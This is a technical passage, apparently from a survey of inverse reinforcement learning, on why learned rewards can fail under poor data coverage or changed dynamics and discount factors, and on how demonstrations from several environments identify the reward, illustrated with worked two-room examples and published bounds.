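A third room, C, extends the two-room example. It has a true reward of 0 and doors to both other rooms. A record of 10,000 steps has 5,000 in A, 4,999 in B and one in C. The learned reward is exactly right in A and B but gives 2 in C. Its average error is 0.0002, and its correlation with the true reward over the record is 0.999. A perfect optimiser that starts in A moves to C and stays there, for a return of 18 under the learned reward but 0 under the true one. The regret is 9, the largest possible. K is 0.9/0.0001 = 9,000, so the bound is 36, which is too large to guarantee anything. If a tenth of the record had come from C and the rest equally from A and B, K would be 9, and the same average error would guarantee a regret of no more than 0.036.

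Gleave and colleagues built such a reward, called "Mirage", for their maze. It equals the true reward except near a distant spot that gives more reward than the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on transitions from an expert, who never goes near that spot. Agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. Mixing the expert's transitions with random exploration raised the distance to 0.40, which revealed the error.

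The two poor rewards in the same maze failed in a similar way, although nobody had sabotaged them. They came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward and a policy together until the policy resembles the demonstrations. Those policies did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the original policies took and wrong elsewhere.

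A learner can get a guarantee with incomplete coverage if it is pessimistic about what it has rarely seen. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains the idea for a single choice among several options. Picking the option with the highest estimated reward is safe only if the data cover all of them, because an option with few samples may have the highest estimate by chance. A pessimistic learner instead picks the option with the highest lower confidence limit, and its loss then depends only on the uncertainty in its estimate for the best option. With one visit to C and 4,999 to B, the lower limit for C would be far below the one for B, and the learner would choose B.

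Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, derive regret bounds for both kinds of learner in one-step decisions. They subtract the error's average over actions in each situation before measuring it, since adding the same constant to every action's reward cannot change the choice. The quotient distance serves the same purpose for sequences of decisions. For rewards learned from people's preferences between trajectories, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a pessimistic learner can match any policy that the data cover, and their lower bounds show that some such coverage is necessary.

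Another approach is to penalise the agent for straying from the policy that produced the data. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that this can guarantee an improvement in true reward if the penalty is based on the χ² divergence. This is the sum of μ²/μ_ref over all states and actions, minus 1, where μ and μ_ref are the shares of discounted time under the new policy and the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives a lower bound on the improvement:

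ρ × (expected learned reward) − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²

Here ρ is the correlation between the learned and true rewards under the reference policy, with both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there. If the reference policy divides its time among the three rooms as the record does, √(1 − ρ²) is only 0.04. But going to C has a χ² divergence of about 8,100, whose square root is 90, so the bound is 2.6 − 3.6 = −1.0, which is also the true change. Going to B has a divergence of 0.64 and a bound of 0.77, so an agent that maximises the bound prefers B. To compute the bound, the agent needs ρ or a lower limit on it. Finding either takes some true rewards from the reference policy, which a record of demonstrations does not contain.

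## Why a reward learned in one environment can fail in another

Every reward compatible with a soft-optimal demonstrator's behaviour leads to the same best policy in the environment where the observer watched the demonstrator. Transfer is harder because it means using the learned reward to choose behaviour in an environment with a different transition law or discount factor. It succeeds if the regret in the new environment is small.

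Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make this precise for changes in the transition law. They call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of transition laws if, under every law in the set, an agent that follows the soft-optimal policy for that reward loses at most ε. The loss is measured per step, as in their quotient-distance bounds, and includes the entropy bonus. Transfer is exact if ε is zero, but they allow a margin because an observer with a finite record cannot realistically expect exact transfer. The same ε applies to every law in the set, so a reward that works under most of the laws but fails badly under one is transferable only for a large ε.

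### When actions change their effects

The shaped two-room reward from earlier comes from a potential of 10 in room B. It is 0 for staying in A, 9 for switching from A, 0 for staying in B and −9 for switching from B.

Now suppose the two actions in room A trade effects, while room B works as before. Pressing "stay" in A takes the agent to B, and pressing "switch" keeps it in A. The learned reward still gives 9 for pressing "switch" in A, and the agent can now receive that reward on every step, for a return of 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. An agent that starts in B also does better under the learned reward by leaving, since leaving gives −9 + 0.9 × 90 = 72 and staying gives 0. The agent therefore ends up in A from either room. Its true return is 0 instead of 9 if it starts in A, and 1 instead of 10 if it starts in B, which are the lowest returns any policy can get. A soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 loses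 about 1.24 per step, so the learned reward is not ε-transferable to the new law for any ε below that.

The payment of 9 originally stood for the discounted potential of room B, 0.9 × 10. When the observer writes the reward as a function of the state and the action, that payment becomes attached to the button, and it stays there when the button no longer leads to B. In general, the learned reward contains the shaping term γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), with the average taken under the old transition law. Only the same term with an average under the new law would be harmless in the new environment. The difference between the two is an error:

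error(s,a) = γ(E_old[Φ(s′)] − E_new[Φ(s′)])

The error is 0.9 × (10 − 0) = 9 for "switch" in A and 0.9 × (0 − 10) = −9 for "stay" in A. The agent behaves in the new rooms as if its reward were (−9, 9, 1, 1).

The same shaping would have remained harmless after the trade if the observer had written it as a function of the next state. The reward would then be 9 for any move from A to B, −9 for any move from B to A, and 0 for remaining in either room, whichever button the agent pressed. After the trade, pressing "stay" in A earns a reward of 9, because that button now leads to B. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that two rewards rank all probability distributions over trajectories in the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping in this next-state form and a positive scale factor. Since a policy and a transition law together produce a distribution over trajectories, shaping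 in this form cannot change the ranking of policies under any transition law, provided the discount factor stays the same.

An economist could easily arrive at the reward (0, 9, 0, −9). A typical approach in economics is to set the payoff of a baseline action to zero in every state, which makes the remaining payoffs unique. If the baseline is "stay", the two-room payoffs are exactly these four numbers. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) cautions that this convention is harmless in models of one-off choices but not in dynamic ones, citing Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014). Rawat and Rust add that a model with the wrong baseline payoff can fit the observed choices perfectly and still give wrong predictions for a new environment.

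In 2018 Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", with generative adversarial imitation learning, which rewards an agent for behaviour that a classifier mistakes for the expert's. That reward depends on how often the expert takes each action in each state, and therefore on the dynamics of the expert's environment. When they disabled two of the ant's legs, it failed completely. Their own method learns a shaping term separately from the reward, and an agent trained on that reward developed a new crawling gait.

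### When the discount factor changes

An observer may also want a machine to plan over a longer or shorter horizon than the person it learned from. Writing the reward as a function of the next state does not help here, because the shaping term contains the discount factor either way.

With a potential of −10 in room B instead of 10, shaping turns the true reward into (0, −9, 2, 11). At γ = 0.9 this leads to the right policy, because staying in B forever earns 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, while leaving and then returning earns 11 + 0.9 × 9 = 19.1. At γ = 0.5, staying in B forever earns 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4, so the agent leaves for the immediate reward of 11. It then stays in A, because going back would give −9 now and a discounted 5.5 for leaving B again. This is the reverse of the right policy, since staying in B is still optimal under the true reward at γ = 0.5.

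The error this time is (γ_old − γ_new)E[Φ(s′)], which is 0.4 × (−10) = −4 for each action that leads to B. The true value of being in B on the next step is only 0.5, so the error outweighs it. The policy reverses once the new discount factor falls below 9/11, or about 0.82.

The table gives the true return of a perfect optimiser that starts in A and plans with each reward.

| Reward used for planning | Original rooms | Actions in A traded | Original rooms, γ = 0.5 |
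|---|---|---|---|
| True: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Φ(B) = 10: (0, 9, 0, −9) | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Φ(B) = −10: (0, −9, 2, 11) | 9 | 4.7 | 0 |

The reward that fails worst after the trade works perfectly at γ = 0.5. The other one fails at γ = 0.5, and after the trade it makes the agent move back and forth between the rooms and do about half as well as it could. An observer who knows only the demonstrator's behaviour can't tell which of the three rewards is the true one, so they can't tell which changes are dangerous.

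### Why even a small change can be enough

If a reward depends on the next state, shaping does not cause errors when the dynamics change. But such a reward is also subject to successor redistribution, which lets the reward for any impossible transition take any value. In the original rooms, the agent cannot press "switch" in A and remain there, but after the trade, the reward for doing so determines what the agent does.

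This can also happen with transitions that the observer has seen many times. Suppose the door out of A opens 80 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, and the learned reward adds 2,000 when it opens and subtracts 8,000 when it sticks. The average is 0.8 × 2,000 − 0.2 × 8,000 = 0, which is correct. If the door wears a little and opens only 79 per cent of the time, the average becomes 1,580 − 1,680 = −100. An agent in A that plans with this reward never tries the door, so it earns 0 when it could earn about 8.8.

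Skalse and colleagues prove that this freedom is complete. For any true reward, any two transition laws, and any target values for the states and actions where the laws differ, successor redistribution under the old law can produce a reward that is indistinguishable from the true one but whose average under the new law equals the target value in each case. The two laws weight the possible next states differently, so the observer can adjust the individual rewards to give the new average any value without changing the old one. If the laws differ everywhere, the recorded behaviour places no constraint on the learned reward in the new environment. Skalse and colleagues have in mind cases such as a robot that learns in a simulator whose dynamics differ slightly from those of the real world.

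Skalse and Abate extend this by showing that the two laws need to differ in only one state. For any observed behaviour, the compatible rewards then include some that are as far apart as possible under the new law, with a STARC distance of 1, the value for opposite rewards. This is because some changes to the reward average to zero under the old law but not under the new one. Adding a very large multiple of such a change makes it dominate the reward in the new environment, and subtracting the same multiple makes it dominate in the opposite direction. The result holds for perfect optimisers, soft-optimal agents and the Boltzmann-rational agents of Ramachandran and Amir.

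One example uses a grid whose edges wrap around. In the training environment the grid is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right ends up one square to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other three moves slip in the same way. One reward gives 1 for any step with a rightward component and −1 for any step with a leftward component. Another gives −1 for a step straight right and 2 for each diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. Both average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down, so no behaviour on the slippery grid can distinguish them. In the new environment, where moves don't slip, an agent with the first reward goes right and an agent with the second goes left.

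Their other extension concerns the discount factor. If the agent's choice in at least one state affects where it goes next, any change of discount factor again allows compatible rewards at a distance of 1. Shaping can add γ_old X to the reward for entering a state and subtract X from the reward for leaving it on the next step. These changes cancel at the old discount factor, but at a new one every visit to the state gains or loses (γ_old − γ_new)X, and X can be arbitrarily large. In the two rooms, a potential of −90 in B is enough to reverse the policy when the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.89.

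These worst-case results establish that the observed behaviour cannot guarantee transfer, but a particular algorithm may still return a reward that transfers well. An algorithm biased towards small or simple rewards is unlikely to assign 2,000 and −8,000 to a door. Skalse and Abate describe how one could restrict the analysis to a set of likely rewards, such as those of low complexity.

### Small changes when rewards have limits

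In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that, for rewards that depend only on the state and the action, a learned reward transfers exactly to a full-dimensional set of transition laws if and only if the observer has identified the true reward up to a constant. A full-dimensional set contains at least one law together with every law close enough to it, for example all the laws within one percentage point of it. A constant is harmless because it adds the same amount to every action under every law. Any other shaping term causes an error under some law in the set, and a soft-optimal agent's action probabilities change with every error that affects how its actions compare, however small.

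An observer who watches only one soft-optimal demonstrator cannot determine the potential, so the learned reward cannot transfer exactly, even to a slightly different environment, unless the observer restricts the form of the reward. However, the resulting loss can be very small. Suppose the observer learned (0, 9, 0, −9) when "switch" in A always worked, and it now fails 1 per cent of the time. For pressing "switch" in A, the error is 0.9 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.09. A soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 that plans with the learned reward loses about 0.0003 per step.

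Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) turn this observation into a guarantee. Under any one transition law, the possible shaping terms form a subspace of the space of all rewards, like a plane through the origin. Changing the law tilts this subspace. They measure the tilt by the largest principal angle θ between the old and new subspaces, which extends the angle between two planes to higher dimensions. The angle is small when the two laws are close.

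Let D be the largest distance between any two rewards that the observer considers possible, and suppose the demonstrator's policy is within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward in the training environment. The learned reward is then ε-transferable to the new law with

ε = (2/η) × max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin² θ}

where η and σ are the constants in the quotient-distance bounds. The proof combines the two bounds. Since the demonstrator does almost as well as possible under the learned reward, that reward must lie close to the true one plus a shaping term of the old law. The shaping term can't be longer than about D, so its distance from the nearest harmless term of the new law is at most about D sin θ. The upper bound then converts the total distance into a loss.

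The guarantee is loose. In the earlier two-room calculation, with rewards between −1 and 1, D is 4 and η is 0.0005. If the door sticks 1 per cent of the time, sin θ is about 0.0034, and the formula allows a loss of 0.73 per step even with a perfect fit in the original rooms. The reward (0, 9, 0, −9) loses only 0.0003, although it is far outside the limits of −1 and 1.

This result rests on different assumptions from those of Skalse and Abate, which is why it appears to contradict their proof that an arbitrarily small change in dynamics allows the largest possible error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider bounded rewards that depend on the state and action, while Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size, which may also depend on the next state.

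The limit on size matters most. In the two rooms, a perfect optimiser that plans with the shaped reward (0, 9, 0, −9) behaves correctly until "switch" in A fails more than one time in nine. Beyond that point it leaves B and takes the penalty of 9, because on average it collects 9 more than once before the door opens again. If the door sticks 20 per cent of the time, its true return from A is 4.2, while the best policy gets 8.8. A larger potential makes the reward more fragile. With a potential of 112 in B instead of 10, the agent goes wrong when the door sticks just 1 per cent of the time. For any amount of sticking, however small, some compatible reward therefore fails, even though none of these rewards depends on the next state.

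Limits of −1 and 1 rule out such potentials. Shaping can then raise B's potential above A's by at most about 1.6, and the door has to stick more than 70 per cent of the time before any compatible reward gives the wrong policy. The same limits also help when the discount factor changes, a case the formula above does not cover. The discount factor has to fall from 0.9 to below about 0.31 before a compatible reward reverses the policy.

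Capping the size of rewards also limits the error that can arise when they depend on the next state. If the rewards for the door opening and sticking cannot exceed 1 in size, and average 0 when the door opens 80 per cent of the time, then at 79 per cent the average is at most 0.0125 away from 0. Dependence on the next state still makes the problem worse, because the observer can introduce a separate error for every state and action, while shaping has only one free number for each state.

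The limit protects transfer only if the demonstrator's behaviour also reveals the scale of the reward. A soft-optimal agent's behaviour reveals the scale relative to its temperature, but a perfect optimiser's does not. For example, taking one hundredth of the true reward and adding shaping with a potential of 1 in B gives (0, 0.9, −0.09, −0.99). This reward is within the limits and explains a perfect optimiser's behaviour in the original rooms, but it fails once the door sticks more than about 1.1 per cent of the time. An observer of a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 could reject it, because an agent with this reward would head for B on only 50.2 per cent of steps, not 71. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore expect similar guarantees to be difficult to prove for perfect optimisers without further restrictions on the reward.

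So the observer has to know in advance how large the true reward can be relative to the demonstrator's temperature. The observer cannot infer this limit from the demonstrations, because shaped rewards of every size explain them equally well.

### Predictions that do not depend on the missing information

Economists often want to predict how people would respond to a particular change, such as a new tax. They call such a prediction a counterfactual. Some counterfactuals are the same under every reward compatible with the observed behaviour, so an economist can make them without knowing which reward is true.

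The simplest case is a known amount added to the reward, with the transition law and the discount factor unchanged. For a soft-optimal agent, every compatible reward equals the true reward plus a shaping term. Adding the known amount to any compatible reward therefore predicts the new behaviour correctly, because the shaping term still has no effect on behaviour when the transition law and discount factor stay the same. Suppose the agent must now pay 1.5 for each step that begins in B. The true reward there falls from 1 to −0.5, and a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 would head for B on 39 per cent of steps instead of 71. An economist who subtracts 1.5 from both actions in B under the shaped reward gets (0, 9, −1.5, −10.5), which leads to exactly the same prediction.

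The charge also has the same effect on the agent's welfare under the true reward and the shaped one. For a perfect optimiser, it lowers the value of starting in A by 9 and the value of starting in B by 10.5. The two rewards give different values, but shaping shifts each room's value by the same amount before and after the charge.

These predictions depend on noise in the demonstrator's choices. If the demonstrator always chose optimally, its choices would imply only that B's reward is at least as high as A's, and the economist could not predict what charge would make the agent leave B. The economist must also know the charge in the same units as the estimated reward.

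Removing an action is safe for the same reason as adding a charge. The shaping terms for the remaining actions do not change, and they still cancel. In the three-room example, we can tell from a soft-optimal agent's behaviour whether it would go to A or C if someone locked room B, which we could not tell from a perfect optimiser's behaviour.

Adding an action can lead to a wrong prediction, even if the economist knows the action's true reward. Suppose a new shortcut from A to B gives a true reward of 0.5. A perfect optimiser with the true reward would take it, for a return of 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 instead of 9. Under the shaped reward, room B has a value of 0, so the shortcut appears to be worth only 0.5, compared with 9 for the old route. The economist would wrongly predict that nobody uses the shortcut.

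A change that multiplies only part of the reward can also make the prediction wrong. If every payoff in room B were halved, the true reward would become (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), and a perfect optimiser would still stay in B. The shaped reward would become (0, 9, 0, −4.5), and an agent optimising it would move back and forth, gaining 9 on each trip to B and losing only 4.5 on each trip back. Multiplying every payoff in both rooms by the same positive number is safe, because it turns each shaping term into another shaping term.

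Reusing a learned reward is generally unsafe when the transition law changes, as the earlier examples show. For rewards that depend on the state and the action, a prediction is certain to be right for every compatible reward only if each shaping term of the old law is also a shaping term of the new one. Very few changes in dynamics meet this condition.

Economists have studied the question for more than a decade. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) cites 2014 papers by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki and by Norets and Tang on counterfactuals in dynamic choice models. The conference paper *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Scott, Souza-Rodrigues and Kalouptsidi, 2016) gave necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying a broad class of counterfactuals, covering both behaviour and welfare, and described the conditions as easy to check. The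 journal version, with the same title (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021), includes changes to the available choices and changes in payoffs that are not simple additions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues apply the conditions to a model of firms entering and leaving a market and to a model of how farmers use their land. In each model, they find that the data determine some counterfactuals of practical interest but not others.

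How reassuring this is depends on which changes matter in practice. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues conclude that the data give a single answer for only a small set of counterfactuals. For the rest, they study how far the data can limit the possible answers.

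## Identifying the reward from several environments

Shaping terms depend on the environment, which makes transfer risky. But this dependence also lets an observer who watches the demonstrator in two environments rule out rewards, because a reward that explains the behaviour in one often cannot explain it in the other. If the two environments differ in the right way, only the true reward and its constant shifts remain.

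The demonstrations can come from two people with the same reward, or from one person whose circumstances change.

### Subtracting one policy from the other

For a soft-optimal demonstrator in a single environment, each choice of value function v gives one compatible reward, λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. Now suppose the observer knows two policies, π₁ and π₂, from two environments with the same states and actions. The reward is the same in both, so the two versions of the formula must agree:

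λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

Moving the policies to one side gives

λ log(π₁(a|s)/π₂(a|s)) = γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] − v₁(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)] + v₂(s)

The reward no longer appears in the equation. The observer can measure the left side, and the right side is linear in the unknown values. There is one equation for each state and action, and two unknowns for each state.

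Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough, either these equations determine the reward up to a constant or no reward fits both policies.

Take the two rooms with λ = 1, before and after the actions in room A trade effects. The agent originally presses "switch" in A on 71 per cent of steps, and after the trade it presses "stay" there on 71 per cent. Its behaviour in B does not change, so the left side is zero for both actions in B. The equation for "stay" in B then reduces to v₁(B) = v₂(B), and the equation for "switch" in B reduces to v₁(A) = v₂(A). For "stay" in A, the left side is log(0.29/0.71) = −0.9, and the equation becomes

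−0.9 = 0.9(v(A) − v(B))

The value of room B is therefore exactly 1 higher than that of room A. The equation for "switch" in A gives the same answer. Putting these values back into the formula gives equal rewards for the two actions in A and rewards 1 higher for both actions in B, which is the true reward, (0, 0, 1, 1), up to a constant. The observer no longer has to assume that the reward depends only on the room, because the two policies imply it. They also rule out the shaped reward (0, 9, 0, −9), which fitted the original behaviour perfectly.

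A second environment can also provide evidence against the model of the demonstrator. In a single environment, every policy that gives all actions a positive probability fits some reward. But if the agent stayed in B on 90 per cent of steps after the trade and otherwise behaved as above, the four equations would contradict each other. The observer would then know that the agent was not soft-optimal for one fixed reward, or that the assumed dynamics, discount factor or temperature were wrong.

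### A test for pairs of environments

Cao and colleagues state their condition in terms of all possible value functions, which makes it awkward to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent condition on one matrix. Let E − γP be the matrix that turns a function v of states into the list of numbers v(s) − γE[v(s′)], one for each state and action. These lists are the shaping terms of the environment, apart from the sign. Placing the matrices for the two environments side by side gives a matrix with 2|S| columns, and the observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

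rank [E − γ₁P₁, E − γ₂P₂] = 2|S| − 1

The rank is the number of independent columns. It is always less than 2|S| because constants are shaping terms in every environment. If the rank is 2|S| − 1, the two environments share no other shaping terms.

For the two rooms, the required rank is 3. The table gives the shaping terms for three environments, with potentials a and b for rooms A and B in the original environment, and c and d in the other two.

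| Room and action | Original rooms, γ = 0.9 | Actions in A traded, γ = 0.9 | Original rooms, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.1a | 0.9d − c | −0.5c |
| A, switch | 0.9b − a | −0.1c | 0.5d − c |
| B, stay | −0.1b | −0.1d | −0.5d |
| B, switch | 0.9a − b | 0.9c − d | 0.5c − d |

A change to the reward can go undetected in both environments only if it appears in both columns. For the original and traded rooms, the bottom two rows require b = d and a = c, and the top row then requires a = b. Only constant potentials remain, so the rank is 3. Observing the agent twice in the original rooms leaves both potentials free, so the rank is 2.

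Changing only the discount factor also works. The "stay" rows for γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 require c = 0.2a and d = 0.2b, and the "switch" rows then require a = b. Rolland and colleagues give the general condition for this to be enough. Constant potentials must be the only ones for which the agent's action never affects the expected potential of the next state. In practice, two people with the same reward and known, different discount factors may be harder to find than two environments.

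Most pairs of environments seem to meet the rank condition. Rolland and colleagues generated pairs of random transition laws with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials. They also recovered the reward on a grid of 100 squares from two demonstrators whose moves were subject to different noise levels, 0.4 and 0.2.

### When no number of environments is enough

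Suppose it rains on some days in the two rooms, and the agent cannot affect the weather. A bonus of 5 for every rainy day adds the same expected amount to the return of every policy, in every environment, so it never affects behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that whenever the state includes a variable like this, which evolves independently of the agent and of everything else, no number of demonstrators can identify the reward up to a constant. Such variables are common in economic models. A model of a small firm, for example, might treat the weather, consumer demand and the stock market this way.

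The rain bonus is harmless, however, when the learned reward is used in a third environment where the agent still has no control over the weather. Rolland and colleagues give a general condition for transfer. Every reward that fits two observed demonstrators leads to the best policy in a third environment if and only if each shaping term shared by the two observed environments is also a shaping term of the third. This means that a demonstration in the third environment would reveal nothing new about the reward. The observer can check the condition without any demonstrations from the third environment by comparing the ranks of two matrices.

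One test uses a standard model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The model has 400 states, so identifying the reward requires a rank of 799, but two firms with different amounts of random variation gave a rank of only 552. The condition for transfer still held, and the recovered reward predicted the firm's behaviour in a third environment, where shocks had a standard deviation of 0.6, compared with 0.02 and 0.04 for the observed firms.

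In another test, the agent moved around a ten-by-ten grid while a randomly changing wind pushed it off course. Demonstrators facing four different distributions of wind were enough for transfer to any other distribution, and further demonstrators added nothing. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that four were enough because the wind can blow in four directions.

Demonstrations at two discount factors can also be enough for transfer to every other discount factor, even if they do not identify the reward. This holds if the agent has one action that commutes with all the others, meaning that taking it before or after another action does not change where the agent is likely to end up. The condition is not necessary, since moves on a grid fail it at the edges but transfer between discount factors still worked on the grid.

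### Why passing the rank test is not enough

All of these results assume that the observer knows the demonstrators' policies exactly. With a finite record, the observer can learn almost nothing from a pair of environments that passes the rank test. For example, the original two-room environment and one where the door out of A sticks 1 per cent of the time pass the test, and they would still pass if the door stuck only once in a million attempts.

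Cao and colleagues warned that solving their equations with estimated policies is reliable only if the matrix is well conditioned, which they measure by the ratio of its largest singular value to its second smallest. The smallest is always zero because of the constants. Rolland and colleagues give a margin for errors in the transition law. If the estimate of each action's transition matrix is off by at most ε, the true environments are sure to pass when the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. This allows an error of about 0.11 if the actions in room A swap effects, but only 0.0025 if the door sticks 1 per cent of the time. The margin does not cover errors in the estimated policies.

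Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which the observer recovers the exact opposite of the true reward. There are two states, 0 and 1, with two actions in each. The demonstrators are soft-optimal with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and receive a reward of 1 for every step in state 1. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the demonstrator does, so the demonstrator chooses actions at random. In the other environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises this probability to 0.25 + β.

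If β is zero, the second demonstrator also chooses at random, and the reversed reward, which is −1 for every step in state 1, explains both demonstrators perfectly. For any β above zero, the pair passes the rank test, but a small β changes the behaviour very little. With β = 0.01, the demonstrator picks action 0 in state 0 on 49.8 per cent of visits, and an agent with the reversed reward would pick it on 50.2 per cent. The observer would need about 50,000 visits to state 0 for this gap to reach two standard errors. Under the reversed reward, the second demonstrator loses about 0.00001 per step and the first loses nothing, so any algorithm that looks for a good fit could return the reversed reward.

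Now put the learned reward to use in a third environment, where action 1 leads from state 0 to state 1, action 0 stays in state 0, and nothing leads out of state 1. An agent with the true reward heads for state 1. An agent with the reversed reward stays in state 0 on about 96 per cent of steps. Its expected loss, including the entropy bonus, is about 4.81 in total, or 0.48 per step. (The transition law printed in the paper gives only about 1.14. The figure of 4.81 matches the law described here.)

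One of the two observed environments sends the demonstrator to state 0 three times as often as the other. This difference is the same for every action in every state, so it does not affect the demonstrator's choices. Identifying the reward requires environments that differ in what the actions do, and here β is the only such difference.

### How different two environments are

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with the second principal angle, θ₂, between the two environments' subspaces of shaping terms. Their guarantee for a single demonstrator uses the largest principal angle. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, until one subspace has no dimensions left. The first angle is always zero here because both subspaces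 contain the constants. The second is zero exactly when the subspaces share more than the constants, which is when the rank test fails.

In the two rooms, the angle θ₂ between the original environment and the one with the traded actions is about 56 degrees. It is 0.19 degrees if the only change is a door that sticks 1 per cent of the time. In the example with the reversed reward, θ₂ is 0.37 degrees for β = 0.01. The observer can compute θ₂ from the transition laws before collecting any demonstrations.

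Suppose the observer finds a reward for which both demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an agent who uses this reward loses at most

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

per step under any transition law whatsoever, where η and σ are the constants that relate loss to quotient distance. The theorem assumes that the discount factor stays the same.

The proof is mostly geometric. Since each demonstrator is nearly optimal for the learned reward, the error in that reward must lie within a narrow band around the shaping terms of each demonstrator's environment, and therefore where the two bands overlap. This overlap is a small region around the constants when the bands cross at a wide angle, but it extends much farther when they are almost parallel. Its farthest point is 1/sin(θ₂/2) times as far from the constants as the edge of each band. In the example with β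 = 0.01, the bands are almost parallel, and the reversed reward lies in their overlap, far from the constants.

The bound depends on the square of the sine, so small angles make the guarantee much weaker. For the same fit, the guarantee for the sticking door is about 79,000 times weaker than that for the traded actions.

Even for the traded actions, the constants make the guarantee useless in practice. With rewards between −1 and 1, λ = 1 and an equal chance of starting in either room, the bound is about 6 × 10¹⁸ times ε̂. To guarantee a loss below 0.1 per step, the observer would need a reward for which both demonstrators were within 2 × 10⁻²⁰ of optimal. With Tsallis entropy instead of Shannon entropy, the factor falls to about 8 × 10¹², which is still too large to be useful. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's algorithm also needs a number of demonstrations that grows as 1/ε̂², so halving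 the guaranteed loss requires four times as many demonstrations.

The angle is a better guide than you would expect from the constants. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested it on a six-by-six grid with two demonstrators, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Both winds had the same strength β, which is the probability that the wind pushes the demonstrator one square further on a given move. Otherwise the move goes as intended. They used strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, with 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or a million trajectories of 100 steps from each demonstrator. They ran the experiment with ten random rewards, each of which gave 1 or −1 for ten randomly chosen combinations of square and move.

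As stronger wind increased θ₂, the recovered rewards became more accurate and transferred better to both test environments, a grid with a full-strength south wind and a windless grid where every move button had changed direction. The improvement was larger on the grid with the changed buttons, as one would expect if the learned rewards still contained shaping terms tied to the actions' old effects. When θ₂ was small, the result depended heavily on the algorithm's initial reward. The experiment also confirmed that the method needs a great many demonstrations, even on a grid of 36 squares.

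### Choosing the environments

An observer who can choose the environments can identify the reward much better than one who cannot. Amin and Singh studied an extreme case, in which the experimenter can build any transition law on a given set of states. Their demonstrator is a perfect optimiser whose reward depends only on the state. Its behaviour gives only inequalities on the reward, but a well-chosen series of them can still determine a numerical value.

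The experimenter first finds the states with the highest and lowest reward by comparing states in pairs. In each pair, the demonstrator can either stay in its current state or move to the other, and its choice shows which it prefers. One environment can hold many such pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates.

Next, the experimenter offers gambles. In the three-room example, where the rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0.9, the demonstrator in C can stay there forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to B with probability p and to A otherwise. It accepts if p is above 0.9 and refuses if it is below. Each choice halves the range in which C's reward can lie, and the experimenter can use the same environment to test every other state in this way. For 100 states, about two dozen environments are enough to find every reward to within 0.001, with the worst state's reward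 set to 0 and the best state's to 1. In general, the number of environments grows as log(d/ε) for d states and accuracy ε. The scale of the rewards and any constant added to them remain unknown because neither affects a perfect optimiser's choices.

Amin and Singh regard such complete control as unrealistic. For an experimenter with a limited set of environments, they propose a greedy rule: pick the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of compatible rewards. They prove that this rule needs more experiments than the best possible strategy by only a logarithmic factor. In their simulations, the experimenter could add walls to a ten-by-ten maze in which one square was worth 10 and five others were worth 1. The best estimate they could get from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

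*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem for soft-optimal demonstrators and finite data. In each round, the learner picks one set of dynamics from a fixed list, and the demonstrator provides one or more trajectories under those dynamics. This suits cases where the environment is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to obtain. For example, a robotics laboratory can easily alter the weight or friction of an object, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

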